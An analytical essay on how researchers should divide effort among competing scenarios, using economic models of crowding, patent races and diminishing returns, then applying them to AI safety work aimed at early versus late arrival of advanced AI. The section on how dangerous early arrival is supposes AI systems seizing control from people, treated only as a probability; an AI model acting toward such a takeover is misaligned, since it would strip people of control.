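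Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists can estimate how many researchers they can't see, because scientists mostly meet colleagues with similar interests and have no good way to find out how large a field is. The size of the field matters less for Hanson's question than for theirs. If the falloff exponent is constant and the same for both scenarios, a newcomer needs only the ratio of effort between them, and doesn't have to know whether a hundred to one means 100 people against 1 or 10,000 against 100. Under finite-stock returns, or where work has a start-up cost, the newcomer needs the actual numbers. A biased sample is a problem in every case, since someone who works among AI researchers will rarely meet anyone studying ems.

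Muldoon and Weisberg also argue that the probabilities in these models can only be people's opinions. A project based on phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, never had a chance of explaining chemical reactions, whatever chemists believed at the time. Differences of opinion can be useful. If 8 of the 20 chemists thought model-building was the better method, and everyone used the method they believed in, the group would reach its best division without a prize, a planner or any knowledge of who was doing what.

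### Projects that are too alike

Researchers can also crowd into similar approaches within a subject. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, analyse two firms that each choose a research project. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produces it receives its full value. The more similar the projects are, the more correlated their results, and moving away from the most conventional approach costs a firm more.

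As a simpler example, suppose two teams are competing to solve a problem first, for a prize of 100. The usual approach has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, it works for everyone who tries it. An unusual approach has an independent 30% chance. If both teams succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

| Second team's approach | First team expects | Second team expects | Chance of a solution |
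|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Unusual | 42.5 | 22.5 | 65% |

Society would benefit if the second team used the unusual approach, but that team would lose 2.5 by doing so, while the first team would gain 17.5. A team that chooses a different approach makes its rival more likely to succeed alone, and gets nothing in return. Two economists who both apply the same standard theory to ems are in a similar position, because they will be right or wrong together.

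The second team would choose the unusual approach if it had more than a one in three chance of working. So the bias depends on variety having a drawback. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer correlation as such, and Dasgupta and Maskin agree that both would want as much variety as possible if it had no drawback. Competition does not always cause the bias. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that more intense competition makes firms develop a greater variety of projects, and that a merger reduces both variety and duplication. A funder who merged two rival groups to stop them repeating each other's work could therefore lose some ideas that only one of them would have tried.

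Dasgupta and Maskin identify a second bias, towards risk. Suppose a rival's result is equally likely to be any quality from 4 to 5, and a firm can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. The average is 4.5 either way. The wider range raises the firm's expected winnings by 0.28 but the expected value to society by only 0.22, because the rival loses 0.06. If the riskier project costs an extra 0.25, the firm will choose it even though the extra cost exceeds the benefit to society. Competition can therefore attract people to risky projects while keeping their methods too similar.

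### Overcrowding in the most promising areas

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) extends this reasoning to a fixed number of researchers choosing among many problems of different value. People working on the same problem share its expected value equally, so each receives the average value of the work done on it. The group should care about the marginal value, which is how much one more researcher adds. When returns diminish, the average is higher than the marginal value, and a newcomer takes the difference from the people already working on the problem.

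This doesn't necessarily lead to a bad division. If adding one percent more people always raises the chance of success by the same percentage, the average value per person exceeds the marginal value by the same factor on every problem, so people still compare problems correctly. Square-root returns have this property, so if Hanson was right that progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, people who compete for equal shares of the value will divide themselves perfectly. The best problems become overcrowded only if adding one percent more people raises the chance of success by a smaller percentage as a field grows. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that this percentage must eventually shrink, since a chance of success can't rise above 100%.

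In the standard model of a patent race, the value of m people's work is proportional to m/(m + c), where c is the number of people needed to obtain half of the possible value. If c is 1 and 18 people compete for equal shares in two scenarios with probabilities of 90% and 10%, 17 choose the likely scenario and one chooses the unlikely one. The best division is 14 and 4, which raises the expected value from 90% to 92% of the maximum. In large groups, competition divides people in proportion to each scenario's probability, whereas the best division is in proportion to the square root of that probability. For large m, marginal value falls as 1/m², so Hanson's original claims about the next researcher and about total effort are both true in this model.

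Hopenhayn and Squintani think that timing causes greater losses. In their example, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, worth 3 and 1. One person solves a problem in a given period with probability 3/8, and two people working together solve it with probability 1/2. The total expected value is 2.50 if both start on the large problem and 2.55 if they start on different problems. But when one has already chosen the large problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from starting on the small one. An individual has less reason to wait than a planner, who can return to the large problem in the next period if it is still unsolved, because someone else may solve it first.

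Switching between problems also wastes effort. When one researcher finishes a problem first, everyone else working on it has to start again on another, so more people are affected when the problem is crowded. If twenty analysts are writing reports on the jobs that AI will replace, and one publishes while the rest are halfway through, the other nineteen all lose some of the value of their work.

The size of the loss depends on how unequal the problems are. In a version of the model where nobody moves after choosing, the best division is worth at most about 20% more than the competitive one. This figure is a rough calculation from an assumed spread of values. Patents would not recover the loss, because it arises from nobody owning the unsolved problems, and patents give people ownership only of solutions. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidies for less profitable lines of research. A foundation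 could go further and act as an owner would, by listing the questions it wants answered about each scenario and commissioning one or two teams for each.

### How much crowding there is

Research concentrates heavily in certain areas. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that chemicals led US patent applications in the early 1980s, and from 1995 computing and electronics led every other area by a factor of about ten. Dasgupta and Maskin cite the sociologist Robert Merton's work on discoveries that several people made independently. They also quote a history of the transistor, which estimates that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one as soon as they knew it was possible. Historians rarely record the teams that failed, so the known cases understate how many people attempted the same thing.

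To judge whether the crowding was excessive, we have to compare the difference in effort with the difference in value. Computing may have deserved ten times as many patents as anything else in 1995, given what people have since done with it. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular proteins have almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical ones. If effort is proportional to the number of submissions, that gap is right under square-root returns when the popular proteins are about seven times as valuable to study. They have to be fifty times as valuable under logarithmic returns, and about 2,500 times as valuable if η is 2. Someone who believes that returns fall steeply should therefore find the same data much more alarming than someone who doesn't.

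### What a crowd is good for

These models leave out some advantages of working on a popular topic. Researchers can share tools, so if a model of the em economy takes ten weeks of work to build, ten cooperating analysts can each spend one week on it instead of one analyst spending all ten. A popular topic is also more likely to have the teachers and textbooks that students need, while a subject with a single expert can disappear when that person retires.

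Criticism may be the most important advantage for research on the future, where no experiment will expose a mistake. Suppose an analyst who works alone has a 50% chance of getting the foundations wrong, as Caplan thought Hanson had, and that such a mistake would make the work worthless. If a second analyst would catch and correct half of these mistakes, their criticism raises the work's expected value from half of what it could be to three-quarters, without any new findings. The second analyst then adds more by criticising that work than by starting alone on a different scenario whenever the different scenario is less than half as likely as the first.

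These benefits explain why a topic should have five people instead of one. They are a much weaker reason to give one topic a hundred times as many people as another, because the tenth critic of a report rarely finds anything the first nine missed. In terms of Kitcher's second model, they make the curve rise slowly at first and then steeply, but it still levels off.

The popular view may also be right. Kitcher models this case too, with scientists choosing between two theories, one of which is true. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains 1, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses 1. Dividing the work lets the community find out which theory is true, but it takes people away from developing that theory, so it yields less than 1 even when it succeeds. Suppose its expected value is 0.5. With odds of 60/40, working only on the likelier theory has an expected value of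 0.2, so the community should divide the work. With odds of 90/10, the expected value is 0.8, so everyone should work on the likelier theory. Clustering therefore makes sense when the evidence is strong and early progress is valuable. It makes less sense for ems and ordinary AI, because research alone can't settle which will come first, so if dividing the work is worthwhile, its benefit has to come from preparation.

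### Choosing as one person

Someone who wants to add as much as possible should think like the twentieth chemist and ask what the group would lack without them. That means comparing the expected marginal value of work on each scenario and ignoring their own chances of ending up on the winning side. They should expect to be rewarded less than their work is worth, since much of the benefit of being different goes to other people.

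Personal fit enters as a further factor. If g is how much a person gets done per hour on a scenario, compared with a typical researcher there, they should choose the scenario where

g · p · x^(−η)

is highest. Under logarithmic returns, ems had a tenfold advantage at the odds of Hanson's bet, so a machine-learning engineer who would be more than ten times as productive, relative to others, on ordinary AI should ignore his advice. Under square-root returns neither scenario had an advantage, so even a small difference in fit decides the matter.

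A group should assign each topic to the person who gives up least by working on it. Suppose an economist would produce 6 useful findings a year about ordinary AI or 4 about ems, and an engineer would produce 8 or 1. If the group wants one person on each topic, it should put the economist on ems, for a total of 12 findings instead of 7, even though the economist would find more on ordinary AI. If each considered only what they do best, both would choose ordinary AI. Few people know in advance how well they would do on an unfamiliar subject, so a month's trial is often worth the time.

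Advice to join a neglected scenario can also go wrong because many people hear it at once. In the earlier example with square-root returns, 83 people worked on scenario A (80% likely) and one on scenario B (20% likely), so the next researcher did more good on B. Suppose 30 newcomers arrive together.

| What the 30 newcomers do | People on A / B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| All join A | 113 / 1 | 8.70 |
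| All join B | 83 / 31 | 8.40 |
| 24 join A and 6 join B | 107 / 7 | 8.80 |

If everyone follows advice that is correct for each person individually, the result is worse than if everyone ignores it. The last person to join B adds less than half of what they would have added on A. The mistake also takes a long time to correct, because A would need more than 400 additional people before a newcomer should again choose B.

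The newcomers can avoid this without a planner if they know roughly how many of them there are. If each joins B with a probability of one in five, B gains six people on average, and the expected value is within 0.01 of the best possible. They could also choose one after another, each counting those who have already chosen, but this works only if the count is up to date. If a research project takes three years to appear in print, everyone who arrives during those years can see the same empty field and enter it. A public list of funded projects would shorten the delay, because newcomers could count the people who had started work on a scenario as well as those who had published.

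## AI safety work for early and for late arrival of advanced AI

People who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, also have to choose between scenarios, which differ mainly in when advanced AI arrives. They often ask when AI will be able to do all AI research and development (R&D) without human help, because they expect progress to speed up greatly after that. A method for monitoring today's systems may be useful if AI reaches that point in 2028, whereas a programme that interests schoolchildren in AI safety can only help if AI reaches it much later.

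### The model proposed in 2015

In 2015, the Global Priorities Project asked the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with powerful technologies, to fund a model of how much good extra resources would do in different AI scenarios, allowing for diminishing returns. The scenarios would differ in when human-level AI arrived, what kind of system achieved it, and whether a better system would soon replace it. The researchers planned to take probabilities from existing forecasts and expert judgement. They also wanted to measure "near-sightedness", or how much worse people prepare for distant problems than for near ones, by checking how well people had predicted the solutions to earlier challenges.

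*AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes the first year of a project led by Cotton-Barratt, for which the institute recommended a grant of $119,670. He presented ideas at a one-day workshop in Oxford and developed informal models of the main quantities. He also decided that the model should separate futures in which one actor uses AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else from futures in which nobody does. His colleague Max Dalton built a model of how money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. Dalton's model suited technical research better than strategy work because technical research gives clearer feedback.

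The full model seems never to have appeared. In a January 2017 talk, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) said the talk would "focus on framing, not answers". The Future of Life Institute's 2023 page for the grant, also titled *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, repeats the plan and lists no results. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the whole round of grants, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, but names few projects. Open Philanthropy thought, with low confidence, that it probably wouldn't have funded any of the six policy and strategy projects itself.

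The 2017 talk did produce a useful formula for comparing work on two scenarios:

ratio of value = odds ratio × leverage ratio.

Leverage is how much good a unit of work does if the scenario happens. If early arrival is half as likely as late arrival, but an hour of work on it has three times the leverage, that hour is worth 1.5 times as much in expectation as an hour on late arrival. This is the basic model's comparison of marginal values, with leverage combining the stakes and the effect of crowding, so it applies to the next researcher's choice and not to the division of total effort.

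### The case for extra weight on early dates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that most people in the field, or at least most of its best labour, should focus on early arrival. He put the chance of full automation of AI R&D at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thinks this work has more leverage because, if advanced AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will have changed less from the one researchers can study now, and the danger will be greater. He also expects people to think better about a situation close to their own.

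Trevor Levin, in a post on the blog Multiplier, quantified these arguments. He first considers when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since these won't all fall on the day AI passes some threshold. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed assigning roughly 15% of the total importance of these decisions to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. These weights fall later than his forecasts for automated R&D because people will still have important decisions to make after it arrives.

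Levin then multiplies the weight before 2029 by three and the weight after 2036 by one third. The column for η = 1 below gives his result. The other two columns apply the allocation rule to the same weights.

| Period | Importance | Leverage | η = 1/2 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 63% | 44% | 34% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 12% | 19% | 23% |
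| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 6% | 13% | 18% |

The multipliers are weak evidence. Levin adapted them from median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they could be totally wrong. They also combine the effect of later crowding with other sources of leverage, which a planner should consider separately. If later crowding explained the whole difference in leverage, then under logarithmic returns, total effort, present and future, should still follow the original weights of 15/25/20/40. People working today should lean towards the early dates only because others will work on the later ones in the future.

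One of Levin's examples shows how much can depend on leverage. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree, which would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 but make no difference afterwards. In a simplified version of the calculation, going straight to work scores 60, the combined importance of the periods before 2037. The degree loses the first 15 points but raises the other 45 to 63, so it scores slightly higher. Tripling the weight of the period before 2029 to account for leverage raises the score for going straight to work to 90, while the degree still scores 63. Any multiplier above 1.2 would favour going straight to work, so Levin's conclusion would hold even if his figure of three were much too high.

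### How dangerous the early scenario is

Greenblatt acknowledges that his view that riskier worlds have more leverage depends on how high he thinks the risk is. Suppose the chance P of avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, rises with safety work along an S-shaped logistic curve. A small amount of extra work then raises P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is largest when success and failure are equally likely.

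| Takeover risk, early / late | Effect of extra work, early / late | Better target at equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 10% | 0.24 / 0.09 | Early |
| 95% / 60% | 0.05 / 0.24 | Late |

Two people who agree about when advanced AI will arrive, and that early arrival is more dangerous, can still have good reasons to prepare for different arrival dates. Someone who thinks takeover is a moderate risk should concentrate on early arrival, where most of the danger is, while someone who thinks early arrival almost certainly means disaster should work on later arrival, where there is still a reasonable chance of success.

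### What the future is worth if people avoid a takeover

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, adds another factor: reducing the risk of takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They compare full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they separately estimate the chance of getting past four further obstacles, assuming no takeover. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second, and each row assumes that people have got past the obstacles above it.

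| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough powerful people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| No failure to improve or combine people's values | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

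Taylor is about four times as optimistic as MacAskill overall, but only the differences between dates matter for dividing effort. On these figures, the future is worth about 30% to 55% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Someone should therefore aim at 2027 if the two dates are equally likely and they could reduce takeover risk by at least that much more there. (Forethought gives 0.14 for Taylor's last total, but her four figures multiply to 0.16. Her advantage for 2035 over 2045 is then about 75%, not 93%.)

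The adjustment for the value of the later future is smaller than some of the differences in leverage. In the example with takeover risks of 40% and 10%, extra work for the early date reduced the risk 2.7 times as much as extra work for the later date. If the later future is worth 1.5 times as much, early work still does 1.8 times as much good. Using Forethought's figures could change which date gets priority if the two have similar leverage, but not if one has a large advantage.

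Much of the case against 2045 depends on China. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage on the three dates, while the chance for the United States falls from 85% to 35%. She thinks Chinese dominance would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. If both countries' chances stayed at their 2027 levels, her estimated chance of avoiding such concentration would rise from 76% to 87% and then 89%, instead of falling back to 75%. Forethought's reasons for the shift include that Chinese companies would have more time to catch up and to develop their own advanced chips. But few people can confidently forecast such a shift nineteen years ahead. The authors say that they could easily have ranked the early date first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

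Their figures also suggest that the value of delaying automation depends on when it would otherwise arrive. A delay from 2027 to 2035 looks beneficial, but a delay from 2035 to 2045 looks harmful unless it greatly reduces takeover risk. In 2017, Cotton-Barratt had listed the date of arrival as a bad thing to target. He wanted people to choose variables that mattered for the outcome and that they could significantly affect, and to know which way to push them.

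### Reasons to prepare for later dates

Forethought thinks work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if automation comes within two to ten years, with direct research most useful near the start and funding near the end. Experienced researchers can begin immediately, but tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. With more time, funders could train people, start organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI workers that people can control. It thinks other work to improve the future, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, probably has the most leverage if automation takes more than ten years, because a takeover is then less likely to make that work pointless.

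Another of its arguments is that resources can grow before they are needed. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, which would multiply it by between two and six over eight years. However, if everyone's resources grow by the same factor G, the later problem is also more crowded. A donor who waits has G times as much to spend, but each unit is worth G^(−η) times as much, so the total changes by a factor of

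G^(1−η).

If returns are logarithmic and the donor's resources grow in step with the whole community's, waiting gains the donor nothing. If these resources grow fourfold, waiting doubles the donor's effect under square-root returns but cuts it to a quarter if marginal returns fall with the square of resources (η = 2). Growth in the community's resources is therefore a reason to save for later only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, or if new opportunities appear that money could not buy before.

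The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general case for long projects in *Broad Timelines* (2026), arguing that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, has a wide range. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks implies a 28% chance that it arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

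Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If we give triple weight to AI arriving in the first five years, as Levin does for arrival before 2029, the book keeps only 57%. A book that would otherwise be twice as good as the writer's best alternative would still be the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival.

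The strongest objection to starting on late scenarios now is that people can do that work later if advanced AI doesn't arrive early. Suppose the field can do 1 unit of work before the early date and another 4 units between then and the late date. If returns are logarithmic and the two kinds of work don't overlap, all of today's effort should go to early arrival if its chance is above 20%. The late scenario will get 4 units even if nobody works on it today, so a little more work on it would help only a quarter as much, if that scenario occurs, as a little more work on early arrival would if AI arrives early.

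Work that increases later effort can escape this objection. Suppose one unit spent now on training people or founding a field adds g units of work before the late date. It beats direct work on early arrival when

g > 4p/(1 − p),

where p is the chance of early arrival. At Ord's 20% within five years, g has to be more than 1. At Greenblatt's 50%, which refers to an earlier milestone, it has to be more than 4. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and it gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years. This shows that g can be very large, though it is a successful example that Ord chose, and many organisations never grow.

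Some long projects also need to begin well before anyone knows whether there will be time to finish them. A government adviser may take ten years to reach a senior post, and hiring ten junior advisers in the final year won't replace that experience. Waiting makes more sense for research that many people could do quickly once the arrival date of advanced AI is clearer.

### Work that helps on more than one date

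A better way to test AI systems could help whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2040. The basic model's assumption that research on one scenario is useless in every other is therefore false here, and the overlap can completely change the best division of effort.

Suppose work aimed at early arrival keeps 80% of its value if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival keeps only 20% if AI arrives early. Let p be the chance of early arrival and a the share of effort aimed at it. Under logarithmic returns, the expected value is

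p·ln(a + 0.2(1 − a)) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − a) + 0.8a).

At even odds, all the effort should go to early work. To see why, start with everything there and consider moving a little to late work. In the early future this loses 0.8 of each unit moved. In the late future it gains only 0.2, because the early work was already 80% as useful there. That gain is worth a quarter more than usual, since the late future has only 0.8 units of useful work so far. Moving effort is therefore a mistake when

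0.8p > 0.25(1 − p),

which holds whenever early arrival has more than about a 24% chance. An even division would need a 22% larger budget to do as well at even odds.

The falloff exponent, which matters so much without overlap, hardly matters here. The threshold is 22% under square-root returns and 28% when η is 2. How well the work transfers matters far more:

| Value early work keeps if AI is late | Value late work keeps if AI is early | All effort should be early above |
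|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 56% |
| None | None | Never |

Early work can deserve most of the effort even when the chance of early arrival is below the threshold. With the figures in the first row and Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, 80% of the effort should still go to early work.

Greenblatt claims an asymmetry of this kind. He expects work focused on early arrival to transfer "pretty well" to later dates and thinks transfer in the other direction looks worse in practice. He gives no percentages and cites no study, so the figures of 80% and 20% only illustrate his claim. Levin gives a reason to expect work for late arrival to transfer poorly, since researchers doing it have to guess how people will be developing AI many years from now. Forethought agrees in part, because researchers who come together to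 work on early arrival can move to other problems if AI takes longer. It adds that putting off work for late arrival sometimes has drawbacks.

There is also evidence that early work can lose its value. Kumar warned in 2016 that researchers could spend years making neural networks safe and then see advanced AI built on a completely different design. Ord notes that nine years before his post, neither large language models nor the transformer design they use existed. If the next nine years bring a similar change, safety work tied to current systems might keep much less than 80% of its value. If it keeps 50%, the threshold more than doubles, and someone who gives early arrival a 40% chance should no longer put all their effort into preparing for it.

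The study of near-sightedness proposed in 2015 could have helped settle this. Researchers could still run a similar study by sorting safety papers from 2016 into those about the systems of the time and those about distant AI, then asking specialists which had proved useful ten years later. This would measure transfer across only one decade, but it would be better than relying on impressions.

Early work could do harm if AI arrives late. One reply to Greenblatt objected that AI companies justify building more powerful systems by saying that such systems are coming soon anyway, so careful people should be at the forefront. If this reasoning speeds up development, everyone has less time to prepare. The objection is to some early strategies rather than to all early work, and it applies much less to an academic who studies how to detect deception in current models.

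The model of overlap treats a unit of early work as a perfect substitute for 0.8 units of late work, but the two may share only some of their questions. Suppose there are three sets of equally valuable questions, one useful on both dates, one useful only if AI is early and one useful only if it is late. Under logarithmic returns, half of the effort should go to the shared questions, and the rest should be split between the other two sets in proportion to the probabilities of early and late arrival. At even odds, the division is 50/25/25. Some work specific to the late scenario is worth doing however much people have learned from the shared questions.

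Hanson's original problem is even more sensitive to this distinction. If 10% of the work on ems also helps with ordinary AI, and vice versa, then at ten-to-one odds and logarithmic returns all the effort should go to ordinary AI. With 100 people on ordinary AI and one on ems, the em scenario would have the equivalent of 11 people. The next hour on ems would be worth slightly less than an hour on ordinary AI, whereas without the overlap it would be worth ten times as much. But if the shared 10% covers only general questions, such as what happens to wages when people can copy workers, the questions that concern only ems are as neglected as before. A newcomer should then work on the em questions and leave the general ones to the larger field.

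### Different people, different dates

People who agree on how likely each arrival date is and on the returns to research should still specialise in different dates. Someone who works at a leading AI company can influence its internal safety rules within months and should concentrate on very early arrival. A secondary-school student can't do much before 2029 and should prepare for later dates. Work on US policy could matter on almost any date, while building relationships with Chinese researchers takes time and becomes more useful if China becomes more competitive in AI.

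Individuals therefore need not divide their time the way the field should divide its effort. Even if 44% of the field's effort should go to the period before 2029, an experienced engineer might spend all their time on it and a new student none.

Ord thinks that people in AI safety already hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it, but he isn't sure because it is hard to see all the work. One person who replied to him took the opposite view, claiming that researchers working on problems other than aligning AI with human goals almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. Levin isn't sure that the present division is far from his 44/24/19/13 split. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists four kinds of work it supports, one of which is projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI came soon. None of these claims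 is based on a published count of the people or money devoted to each arrival date.

Such a count would have to allow for overlap, because many projects are useful for more than one arrival date. A funder could ask each team what it would stop doing if it knew that advanced AI would arrive in 2028, and what it would stop doing if the date were 2040. Work that the team would continue in both cases is shared. This follows Cotton-Barratt's point that uncertainty about the date affects decisions only if people would do different work depending on when AI arrives. If most work were shared, the disagreement about dates would concern only a small part of the budget.

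Newcomers could use the rest of the count to decide which period to work on. Suppose 60% of date-specific work was for arrival before 2029, 20% for 2029–2032, 10% for 2033–2036, and 10% for later. If Levin's weights were right, his multipliers left out present crowding, and returns were logarithmic, the next hour of work would do the most good on 2033–2036. It would do more than two and a half times as much good there as on the period before 2029, even though the period before 2029 should still get the largest share of the total.
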